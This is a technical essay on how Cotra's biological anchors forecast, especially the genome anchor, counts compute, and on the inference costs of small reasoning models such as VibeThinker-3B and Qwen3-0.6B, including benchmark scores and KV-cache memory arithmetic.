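# Counting inference compute in biological anchor estimates when small models reason at length

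## What do the biological anchors and the genome anchor count?

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when AI developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra developed it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The method takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation, then uses facts about brains, genomes and evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train a machine equivalent. The forecast has two parts, which the research organisation Epoch AI lays out in a visual summary. The first uses biology to estimate how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The second estimates the year in which someone could pay for that much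 computation, and does not use biology.

Cotra considered six anchors. One of them, the genome anchor, combines the compute needed to run a brain with a very small number of learned parameters. Small language models that write long chains of reasoning now have a somewhat similar combination of high inference compute and few parameters, so it matters exactly what the anchor counts.

### The terms

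A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces about three quarters of a word long. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, produces one new token.

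Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, stochastic gradient descent slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming learn to write at length before they answer, and the tokens they write while working towards the answer are called reasoning tokens. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Inference compute, or runtime compute, is the FLOP used to run the finished model.

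### The formula

For the anchors that involve a model of a definite size, Cotra estimates training compute with one product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that turn P into the number of samples the model must learn from. Each sample is one horizon long, so the formula multiplies the FLOP per subjective second by the number of subjective seconds in a sample and then by the number of samples.

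A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The unit is needed because computers have no natural speed. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example of a model that runs on a thousand times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. Per subjective second, this model uses about as much computation as the brain does in one second.

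Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she centred F ten times higher, at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. The factor of ten is a judgement about engineering. Karnofsky, in his lay summary *Forecasting transformative AI*, says it allows for the possibility that digital brains are less efficient than human ones. Cotra also cites a brief comparison in which human technologies consumed roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, which puts a factor of ten at the optimistic end of the range.

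To convert F to a parameter count, the report estimates the FLOP per parameter in a forward pass and the number of forward passes per second. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass; in the simplest design, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second would be enough for a transformative model, and gave three comparisons. Each synapse in the brain receives a firing event roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, so if parameters resemble synapses, the model should use each one about that often. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type slightly more than one, so a model that handles one token per pass could keep up with a few passes a second. Human reaction times range from about 250 milliseconds down to 100 for fighter pilots and professional gamers, which would require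 4 to 10 passes a second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred the distribution at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. The comparisons with speech and reaction time match the model to the pace of a person's visible behaviour, so they don't account for a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

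H is harder to pin down. Cotra defines it as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her list of things that stretch it, among them sparse or noisy feedback, actions whose consequences take a long time to play out, and inputs that are rare but very important. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, offers two extremes: balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so the horizons could differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. Pretraining sits at the very short end, with a horizon of one token. (The "time horizon" in later AI benchmarks is something else: the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes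 at a given rate of success.)

Karnofsky explains that a million tries at an hour-long task take far more compute than a million tries at a one-second task. H is the length of a try. But a long task can have a short horizon if a model can learn it as a chain of shorter tasks.

Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Her case for the long end starts from how slowly gradient descent learns. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 years of human reading, and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that runs on language. A transformative model, she argued, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and researchers were unlikely to write a learning algorithm that good by hand. They would more likely have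 to train a model that develops its own way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar and selected over whole generations, so telling which of two similar models learns better might take months or years of subjective experience. Cotra offers this only as a naive default. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* is more doubtful that anyone can use horizon length for numerical forecasts at all, because it is hard to measure and because training on easier or related tasks first can greatly reduce the compute needed.

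That leaves K and α. Cotra gives both of them probability distributions, with α around 0.8, which means that a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the samples. She puts in single values, 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, in a worked example, the cost of training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person can. The example takes a horizon of one subjective hour, F of 10¹¹ and at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters, and arrives at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The printed line has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be. Only 3 × 10⁹ reproduces the printed answer.)

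### The six anchors

Two of the anchors count computation in nature directly instead of using the formula, as the other four do. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP for growing up. It then multiplies the result by about a thousand, partly because artificial systems learn from much more data than children do. The evolution anchor multiplies 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the estimated total for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment since the first neurons, by about 10¹⁶ seconds.

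| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median training FLOP, 2020 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like F, ordinary P, H around 32 subjective seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like F, P from the genome, H of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-like F, ordinary P, H around 9 subjective hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
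| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-like F, ordinary P, H around 1 subjective year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that training would take more compute than any of the anchors predicts. The lifetime figure was 10²⁷ FLOP before Cotra lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020, reasoning that someone would have built transformative AI by then if those amounts were enough. The largest training run she considered, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, had used about 10²³ FLOP.

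In the three neural network anchors, raising F tenfold raises the training estimate nearly a hundredfold, because a model that does more work per second also has more parameters, and more parameters require more samples. In the genome anchor, the number of samples doesn't depend on F.

### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes (7.5 × 10⁸ bytes) of information, since each base pair is one of four letters and a byte can record four base pairs. The genome anchor supposes that a transformative model needs as many parameters as the genome has bytes, while still running at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. The intuition is that evolution searched a space of compact genomes, each of which builds a large brain. That space is much smaller than the space of all possible large brains, and human researchers might be able to search a similarly small one.

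The genome anchor lowers P from the neural network anchors' value of about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 7.5 × 10⁸ and leaves F unchanged. At α = 0.8, the lower P cuts the number of samples about 30,000-fold. Cotra let P range over about three orders of magnitude on either side of the genome figure. She kept the horizon long because the anchor concerns abilities that evolution selected for, and spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 32 subjective years, centred around 5. The median was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

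Multiplying the central values by hand gives a different number. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a model of 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters needs about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ samples, or 29 per parameter. The middle of the horizon range is about 1.7 × 10⁸ subjective seconds. So:

10¹⁶ × (1.7 × 10⁸) × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.7 × 10³⁴ FLOP

That is about twelve times the published median, which Cotra took from a simulation that draws the inputs, including K and α, from probability distributions. Random draws alone would not necessarily produce such a gap, because when independent factors each spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the median of their product is the product of their medians. The same two constants also overshoot the published medians of the neural network anchors, by between 2 and 20 times, so 1,700 is probably on the high side of the values the simulation uses for K. Working backwards from the published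 median of 3 × 10³³ gives a little over two samples per parameter. Scaling the published median up or down is safer than starting again from the raw product.

Cotra distinguishes two things the anchor might mean, and she doubts both, though not equally.

Taken literally, the genome anchor implies that researchers starting in 2020 could, with two to five years of effort, design a transformative architecture with only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Cotra was "quite skeptical". Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, and this one would have to perform millions. She calls ordinary networks "agnostic" because their builders need to know very little about how brains work. Cutting the parameters by a factor of more than a million makes the design much closer to conventional programming, where the builders have to supply the knowledge themselves. A program can combine few parameters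 with heavy computation. Cotra's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, a mostly conventional program that learned some of the weights in its evaluation function from master games. But she argued that if this were an easy way to get good results in language or games, researchers would already have used it, because they would have needed far less training compute. They would have to either work out how the genome specifies a brain and copy that mapping, or invent another one just as good. Even then, nobody knew whether gradient descent could search the resulting space effectively. Training might need far more samples per parameter than usual, or have to work without gradients, and then the formula would underestimate the training compute.

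The other reading assumes an ordinary large neural network trained mostly on short-horizon data, and uses the genome only to estimate how much the network must learn from experience lasting years. If all the information evolution accumulated over such spans fits in 750 megabytes, perhaps a network needs only as many long-horizon samples as a model with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters would. Cotra found this reading more compelling, and it accounts for most of what credence she gave the anchor, although she saw no strong reason to prefer the genome to other ways of guessing the long-horizon share.

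Cotra objects to both readings by comparing humans with mice. A mouse's genome is essentially the same size as a human's, but its brain is far smaller. If the genome determines how much compute learning to learn takes, then it should be cheap to train a model that runs on a mouse-like 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second to master new video games. Cotra assumed one subjective hour per sample and one sample per parameter, and estimated that the training would cost $2.25 million. No such model existed in July 2020, despite various attempts, and she took that as substantial evidence against the anchor.

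The argument is weaker than it looks because the low cost depends on assuming one sample per parameter. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the values she used for the ordinary network in the video-game example, the same calculation gives about $77 million. She had calculated $200 million for the ordinary network, and thought it unsurprising that nobody had spent that much on something with so little commercial value. If the cost is $77 million, the absence of a game-learning model in 2020 is much weaker evidence about which of the two hypotheses is right.

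### Running compute as a choice

All four anchors that use the formula treat F as a fixed property of the model. Cotra knew this was a simplification. In a footnote, she notes that researchers can often choose how many forward passes a network runs per second, though they can't change its number of parameters once it exists, and that her figures assume a model running at "human speed". She was thinking of a developer who runs a model faster because training with horizons of subjective years would otherwise take too long. A model sped up this way also processes more data, and its FLOP per subjective second stay the same.

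Reasoning models vary how much computation they use from problem to problem. The same network can answer at once or write tens of thousands of tokens first. Scientists at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research report that these models do the most processing on the same kinds of problems that take people longest. Reasoning models bear directly on Cotra's complaint that nobody was getting impressive results from few parameters and a great deal of computation. They add computation by running a small network over and over, which she had not described, rather than by making each parameter do millions of operations in one step.

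A model with 3 billion parameters, four times the genome figure, might write 40,000 tokens on a contest problem that a person gets 12 minutes to solve. That is about 56 forward passes for every second the person has, while the 2020 report allowed for at most 10. The definition of the subjective second does not settle how to enter this in the formula. If we measure the attempt by its data, 40,000 tokens are about 30,000 words, or between two and three subjective hours at reading pace, so the attempt gets longer and F stays the same. If we instead fix the attempt at the person's 12 minutes, F rises with every token the model writes.

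## How well do small models solve problems when they reason at length?

The example of a 3-billion-parameter model working on a contest problem is close to a real one. In June 2026, researchers at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, released VibeThinker-3B, a language model that scores 94.3% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scores 94.2%. Students get three hours for the exam's 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each.

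### VibeThinker-3B

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and did only post-training. They began with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate worked solutions written by stronger models. For the second round, they kept only hard material by removing solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens and problems that their earlier VibeThinker-1.5B solved more than a quarter of the time. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, then code, then science, with automatic checks on the answers. Next, they trained a single model on correct solutions from the models that each of these stages had produced. A last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions.

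For reinforcement learning on reasoning, the team used a window of 64,000 tokens, the most text the model could handle in one attempt. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they had started at 16,000 tokens and widened the window to 32,000, which gave better results with less compute. The same approach harmed the larger model because a short window cut off its long solutions and trained it to stop early, and widening the window later did not fully fix this. Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger model already reasoned better at the start, so there was less rambling for a short window to remove. Once the model was accurate at mathematics, they encouraged brevity by rewarding shorter correct solutions slightly more than longer ones.

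The table gives some of the reported scores, in per cent. LiveCodeBench and OJBench consist of programming problems and check answers by running the code. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
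| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 93.2 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not public | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the other models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards, and that test conditions varied. *EdgeRock* (2026), a report on another 4-billion-parameter model, gives Qwen3.5-4B 75.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, nearly 14 points more than the table does.

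Training on leaked test problems probably doesn't explain the high scores. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on 32 problems from eight LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026. The model made four attempts at each problem, and 123 of the 128 submissions passed every hidden test. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, training had finished before these contests.

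Xu and colleagues also tested a way of running the model that uses more compute. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five key claims from each, tries to refute them, and chooses the final answer by a vote that gives more weight to solutions whose claims survive. This raises the AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1%, which halves the errors but uses more than 32 times as many tokens. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the score rises from 76.4% to 80.6%.

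### Other small models

VibeThinker-3B is unusually strong for its size, but several other small models come close. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter DASD-4B-Thinking by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). They used 448,000 examples, mostly solutions written by GPT-OSS-120B, and the model scored 83.3% on AIME 2025 and 68.4% on GPQA-Diamond. MiniCPM5-2B, which was available by October 2026, has only 2 billion parameters and averages 87.8% over the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026 in the *EdgeRock* comparison.

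Most models of this size do far worse. *Think Twice* (2026) lists AIME 2026 scores of 0.4% for Llama 3.2 3B and 41% for SmolLM3 3B, which have the same number of parameters as VibeThinker-3B. Training accounts for the difference. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a single network, VibeThinker-1.5B, to reason at length raised its AIME 2024 score from 6.7% to 80.3%.

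Models near the genome anchor's 750 million parameters are much weaker. Qwen3.5-0.8B scores zero on AIME 2026 in the *Think Twice* list, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the next table scores 13.3% on AIME 2025. Better training may raise those scores, as it did for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but for now the evidence that small models can reason well comes from models with two to five times the genome anchor's parameter count.

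### How many tokens they write

Xu and colleagues do not give an average number of tokens per problem for VibeThinker-3B. A user reported on the model's Hugging Face page that it averaged about 7,000 tokens per problem on 80 small logic puzzles, including retries when it got the output format wrong. Contest problems probably take more. When another user complained that the model often stopped before it had finished reasoning, its developers at WeiboAI replied that hard logic problems might need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens.

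Other small models have better published counts. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares four of them on AIME 2025 and three other sets of mathematics problems. One, labeled DS-Qw-1B, is almost certainly the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its large reasoning model R1.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | Average of four sets | Tokens per answer |
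|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 13.3% | 43.8% | 8,723 |
| DS-Qw-1B | 1.5 billion | 20.0% | 54.7% | 8,589 |
| Qwen-4B | 4 billion | 40.0% | 65.7% | 6,155 |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 50.0% | 71.8% | 3,573 |

These averages include many problems easier than the AIME. Newer models also tend to write more. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B averaged 18,200 tokens per answer on the paper's development problems. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model reached a limit of 34,000 tokens in 32% of its answers to one set of mathematics problems.

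For a small model on a hard problem, 40,000 tokens is a reasonable figure. It is about twice the Qwen3.5-4B average and fits within the window that VibeThinker-3B was trained with. It is too high for a typical contest problem, where 10,000 to 20,000 would be a better guess.

Much of the length is also unnecessary. *Concise-9B* trained Qwen3.5-4B further on a selection of the model's own correct answers, after which it used 57% as many tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy on the development problems. That reduces 18,200 tokens to about 10,400. Olmo-3-7B-Think, from another developer, used only 9,800 tokens before the same training, which shortened its answers by at most 4%. The number of tokens a model writes depends on its training as well as on the problem, so it is a poor measure of how much computation the problem requires.

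### Do small models make up for size by writing more?

VibeThinker-3B raises the possibility that a small model can do whatever a large one does if it thinks for longer. Comparing models from different companies can't settle this, because their training differs too much. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models had four tasks: adding up a list of numbers, checking whether brackets close properly, deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each task can be made harder just by lengthening the input, which ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random examples at each length. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens.

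At each model size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the input grew:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items, p₀ is the success rate on the shortest inputs, and p∞ is the floor that success falls to on very long ones. The parameter ν sets how quickly performance decays. When the floor is near zero, a model's success rate at n = ν is about 37% of p₀. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 364 for the 70-billion one. Across the five models, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% credible interval of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the manageable length by about 1.6, and doubling the length takes about 2.7 times as many parameters. The exponent was also between 0 and 1 on the other three tasks.

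Correct answers got longer as the inputs did, but at a given input length the small and large models used about the same number of tokens. On the list-position task, the estimated exponent linking answer length to model size was −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25. Laber and colleagues suggest that a problem may require a certain number of steps regardless of model size, and that training rarely rewards short answers.

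Small models' correct answers were no longer than larger models', which suggests that small models didn't make up for their size by writing more. When an input was too long for a small model, the model usually got the answer wrong or, on the brackets task, often gave none. A constant chance of error on each item would produce an exponential decline in accuracy. If that explains the decline, the smallest model makes a mistake on roughly one number in 26 and the largest on one in 364. Writing more steps doesn't help unless the model uses them to catch its mistakes.

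Other measurements seem to conflict with those of Laber and colleagues, but they include wrong answers, while Laber and colleagues counted only correct ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Constructing Reverse Thinking* that larger models give shorter responses on average, because small ones produce more redundant and incorrect material. In the table above, the 0.6-billion-parameter model also writes more than either of the 4-billion ones. A small model that fails to solve a problem can still write for a long time, which raises its average length.

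The experiment is limited to one family of models, built on base models from two developers, and to mechanical tasks that a short program could do. The models also learned by distillation, and a small model with more reinforcement learning might check its work better. Reasoning at length does let a small model solve problems it would otherwise fail, as VibeThinker-1.5B shows. But the experiment's results show that a small model does not necessarily match a large one with the same training just by writing more.

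### Reasoning and knowledge

VibeThinker-3B scores about the same as DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026 but 12 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain results like this. They argue that solving problems with checkable answers repeatedly uses a small set of procedures (searching, testing constraints, correcting errors and combining intermediate results), which could fit into few parameters. Broad knowledge, they argue, takes many parameters however good the training is, because it consists of so many separate facts and concepts. In 2025 the team was more hopeful, writing that better methods could close the knowledge gap they saw in VibeThinker-1.5B.

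Some evidence from the *EdgeRock* comparison fits the hypothesis. MiniCPM5-2B beats the 4-billion-parameter EdgeRock-4B on the AIME but does worse on two tests that depend more on knowledge.

GPQA-Diamond is weaker support than it looks, because scores on it don't follow model size very closely. Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2%, while GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, scores 75.0%. The benchmark's questions also require reasoning, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks facts. VibeThinker-3B may also lack some scientific knowledge because it started from a model that specialised in code.

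The other half of the hypothesis, that reasoning fits into few parameters, also has problems. Strong models all score above 90% on AIME 2026, so their scores barely distinguish them. On OJBench, where scores are lower, VibeThinker-3B gets 38.6% and Gemini 3 Pro gets 58.8%, and knowledge of obscure facts is unlikely to explain such a large gap in programming. The logic puzzles need no outside knowledge, yet the user who ran them put VibeThinker-3B at 85% at best, about the same as a compressed copy of Qwen3.5-4B. The tasks that Laber and colleagues used need no outside knowledge either, and performance on addition kept improving as models grew to 70 billion parameters.

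A proper test would train models of several sizes on the same data with the same methods, then give them problems that supply every fact needed and factual questions that need no reasoning. If Xu and colleagues are right, scores on the problems should level off at a few billion parameters while factual recall keeps improving. The factual half could use the method in *The Cost of Compression* (2026), which teaches models a known number of new facts and measures whether recall gets worse as the number grows. The test could also check whether extra reasoning tokens improve recall. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that models with longer answers were not more accurate, but those models didn't reason before answering.

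Even if the hypothesis holds, contest mathematics and programming are not transformative work. A contest problem is short, states everything the solver needs, and has an answer that a program can check. These properties also make it easy to train on. Running a company has none of them and requires a lot of specialised knowledge. Raschka notes that VibeThinker-3B was not trained to use software tools or to work as a programming agent, which are much smaller steps towards transformative work. The model's parameter count is well within the range that Cotra allowed around the genome figure, but high contest scores are only weak evidence that a transformative model could be that small.

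## What does it cost a small model to reason through one problem?

A 3-billion-parameter model that writes 40,000 tokens performs about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Half of this is arithmetic with the model's parameters, and the other half relates each new token to the ones before it. The chip also has to fetch a record of all the earlier tokens from memory for each new token. In the total time this takes over the 40,000 tokens, the chip could have performed another 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 17 times as many as the model uses.

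### Arithmetic

At two operations per parameter per token, a model with P parameters performs about 2PT FLOP to write T tokens. For the 3-billion-parameter model:

2 × (3 × 10⁹) × 40,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

Estimates of training compute usually count only this kind of arithmetic. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains that most training uses short stretches of text, for which the parameters account for nearly all the computation. They account for a smaller share in a long chain of reasoning because of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones.

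In every layer of the network, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each new token, each a list of numbers. It compares the query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys matched best. Several units called heads do this in parallel in each layer. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) counts 4As FLOP for a token with s tokens before it, where A is the number of layers times the number of query heads times the size of each head. In an answer of T tokens, the average token has T/2 tokens before it, so attention takes 2AT² FLOP over the whole answer, which quadruples when the answer doubles in length.

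VibeThinker-3B has the same architecture as its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. According to Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, that model has 36 layers, each with 16 query heads of size 128, so A is 73,728:

2 × 73,728 × 40,000² ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The two amounts happen to be almost equal at this length. At 4,000 tokens, attention would add only 10% to the parameter arithmetic.

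### Memory

The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache instead of recomputing them, and it rereads the whole cache for every new token. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so each layer stores only two sets per token. At two bytes per number, the cache grows by 36,864 bytes per token across all layers. After 40,000 tokens it takes up 1.5 GB, compared with 6 GB for the model's weights.

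The cache is fairly cheap to store but expensive to reread. The average token requires reading half of the final cache, so the whole answer requires about 29 terabytes of reading:

36,864 × 40,000² / 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹³ bytes

According to Singh, Nvidia's B200, a chip for running AI models, can read 8 terabytes a second from memory and perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 281 FLOP for each byte read. At these rated speeds, reading the cache would take 3.7 seconds and all the arithmetic would take 0.2 seconds. Real systems run slower.

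To put arithmetic and memory into one sum, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) convert bytes into equivalent FLOP, or eFLOPs, in their study *Kinetics*. They multiply the bytes read by I, the number of FLOP the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one byte. If c is the number of bytes the cache stores per token, and the problem statement is short, then:

Cost = 2PT + 2AT² + I × cT²/2

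With I at 281, reading the cache takes 8.3 × 10¹⁵ eFLOPs, and the total is 8.8 × 10¹⁵, or 36 times the parameter arithmetic alone. Adding the terms assumes that the chip can't read and calculate at the same time. If it could, only the larger term would count, and the total would fall by about 5%.

Cotra's F counts operations, so the comparable figure is the 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP that the model performs. The eFLOP total measures how much chip time the attempt uses, so it is the better guide to price.

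For a more typical attempt of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, the total would be 6 × 10¹⁴ to 2.3 × 10¹⁵ eFLOPs, or roughly a fifteenth to a quarter as much. Using the average length can also underestimate compute, because attention compute depends on the average of the squared length. If half of a model's answers have 10,000 tokens and half have 30,000, attention takes 25% more compute than if every answer had 20,000.

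### A model close to genome size

Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million parameters, a little below the genome anchor's 750 million. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists 28 layers, each with 16 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values. The model has a fifth as many parameters as the 3-billion-parameter model but stores three times as many bytes per token in its key-value cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues put this cache at 3.5 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with 1.2 GB for the weights.

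The report lists a maximum length of about 32,000 tokens for Qwen3-0.6B, so the table compares the two models at that length as well.

| | 3B model, 40,000 tokens | 3B model, 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter arithmetic (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹³ |
| Attention arithmetic (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cache reading (terabytes) | 29 | 19 | 59 |
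| Cache reading (eFLOPs) | 8.3 × 10¹⁵ | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.65 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total (eFLOPs) | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

For an answer of the same length, Qwen3-0.6B does less than half as much arithmetic as the larger model. When memory access is also counted, Qwen3-0.6B uses three times as much compute as the larger model, and reading the cache accounts for about 99% of its total.

Cache size depends partly on a model's design. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B stores three times as many numbers per token as Qwen2.5-3B, which is almost the same size. Singh calculates that DeepSeek-V2, which is hundreds of times larger than Qwen3-0.6B, needs only 69,120 bytes per token because it stores keys and values in compressed form. Qwen3-0.6B needs 114,688. A model with a genome-sized parameter count can therefore have either a large or a small cache.

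### The Kinetics study

Sadhukhan and colleagues wanted to know which model to run on a fixed budget. They tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, and all but the smallest on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In one set of experiments, each model attempted each problem once, and the researchers varied the length limit up to about 32,000 tokens. In the other, they kept the limit fixed and varied the number of attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. For each budget, they looked for the model and length, or model and number of attempts, that solved the most problems.

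When budgets were measured in FLOP alone, every model size was the best choice over some range. When they were measured in eFLOPs, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible, and the 14-billion-parameter model was best over much of the range. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited much from answers longer than 10,000 tokens. Below about 14 billion parameters, using extra resources for a larger model worked better than using them for longer answers or more attempts. Choosing by eFLOPs reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

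The 14-billion-parameter model's advantage is less clear at low budgets. The main text says it beats the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even at accuracies below 40%, but an appendix says the lead alternates between it and the 4-billion-parameter model until accuracy passes 40%.

Counting only FLOP favours small models for two reasons. First, the cache shrinks much more slowly than the model. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18%, so halving the model's size halves the parameter arithmetic but saves little memory traffic. Second, a small model usually needs a longer answer to make up for its size, and the memory traffic from reading the cache grows with the square of the answer's length. Sadhukhan and colleagues compare a 14-billion-parameter model that writes 8,000 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter one. If only parameter arithmetic counted, the smaller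 model could write about 24,000 tokens with the same resources, which is enough for most of the tasks. With memory traffic included, it could write only about 9,000.

Generating 40,000 tokens with the 3-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as generating 8,600 tokens with Qwen3-14B if compute is estimated from parameter counts, or nearly 19,000 if it is measured in eFLOPs.

Sadhukhan and colleagues report that attention, counting memory traffic, takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as parameter arithmetic once an answer passes 4,096 tokens. The table's ratios fall within this range, at 36 for the 3-billion-parameter model at 40,000 tokens and about 430 for Qwen3-0.6B. But with I at 281, the ratio for the 3-billion-parameter model is only 3.6 at 4,096 tokens and doesn't reach ten until about 11,000, so ten is not a firm minimum.

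### How general is the 14-billion threshold?

The threshold depends on how many problems a chip works on at once. The cost formula leaves out reading the model's weights, because one reading can serve every problem in a batch, whereas each attempt has its own cache. This is reasonable for a large cloud service. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, enough for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 125 attempts at their full length of 40,000 tokens. Each attempt's share of the weight reading would then be about 2 terabytes, compared with 29 terabytes for reading its cache.

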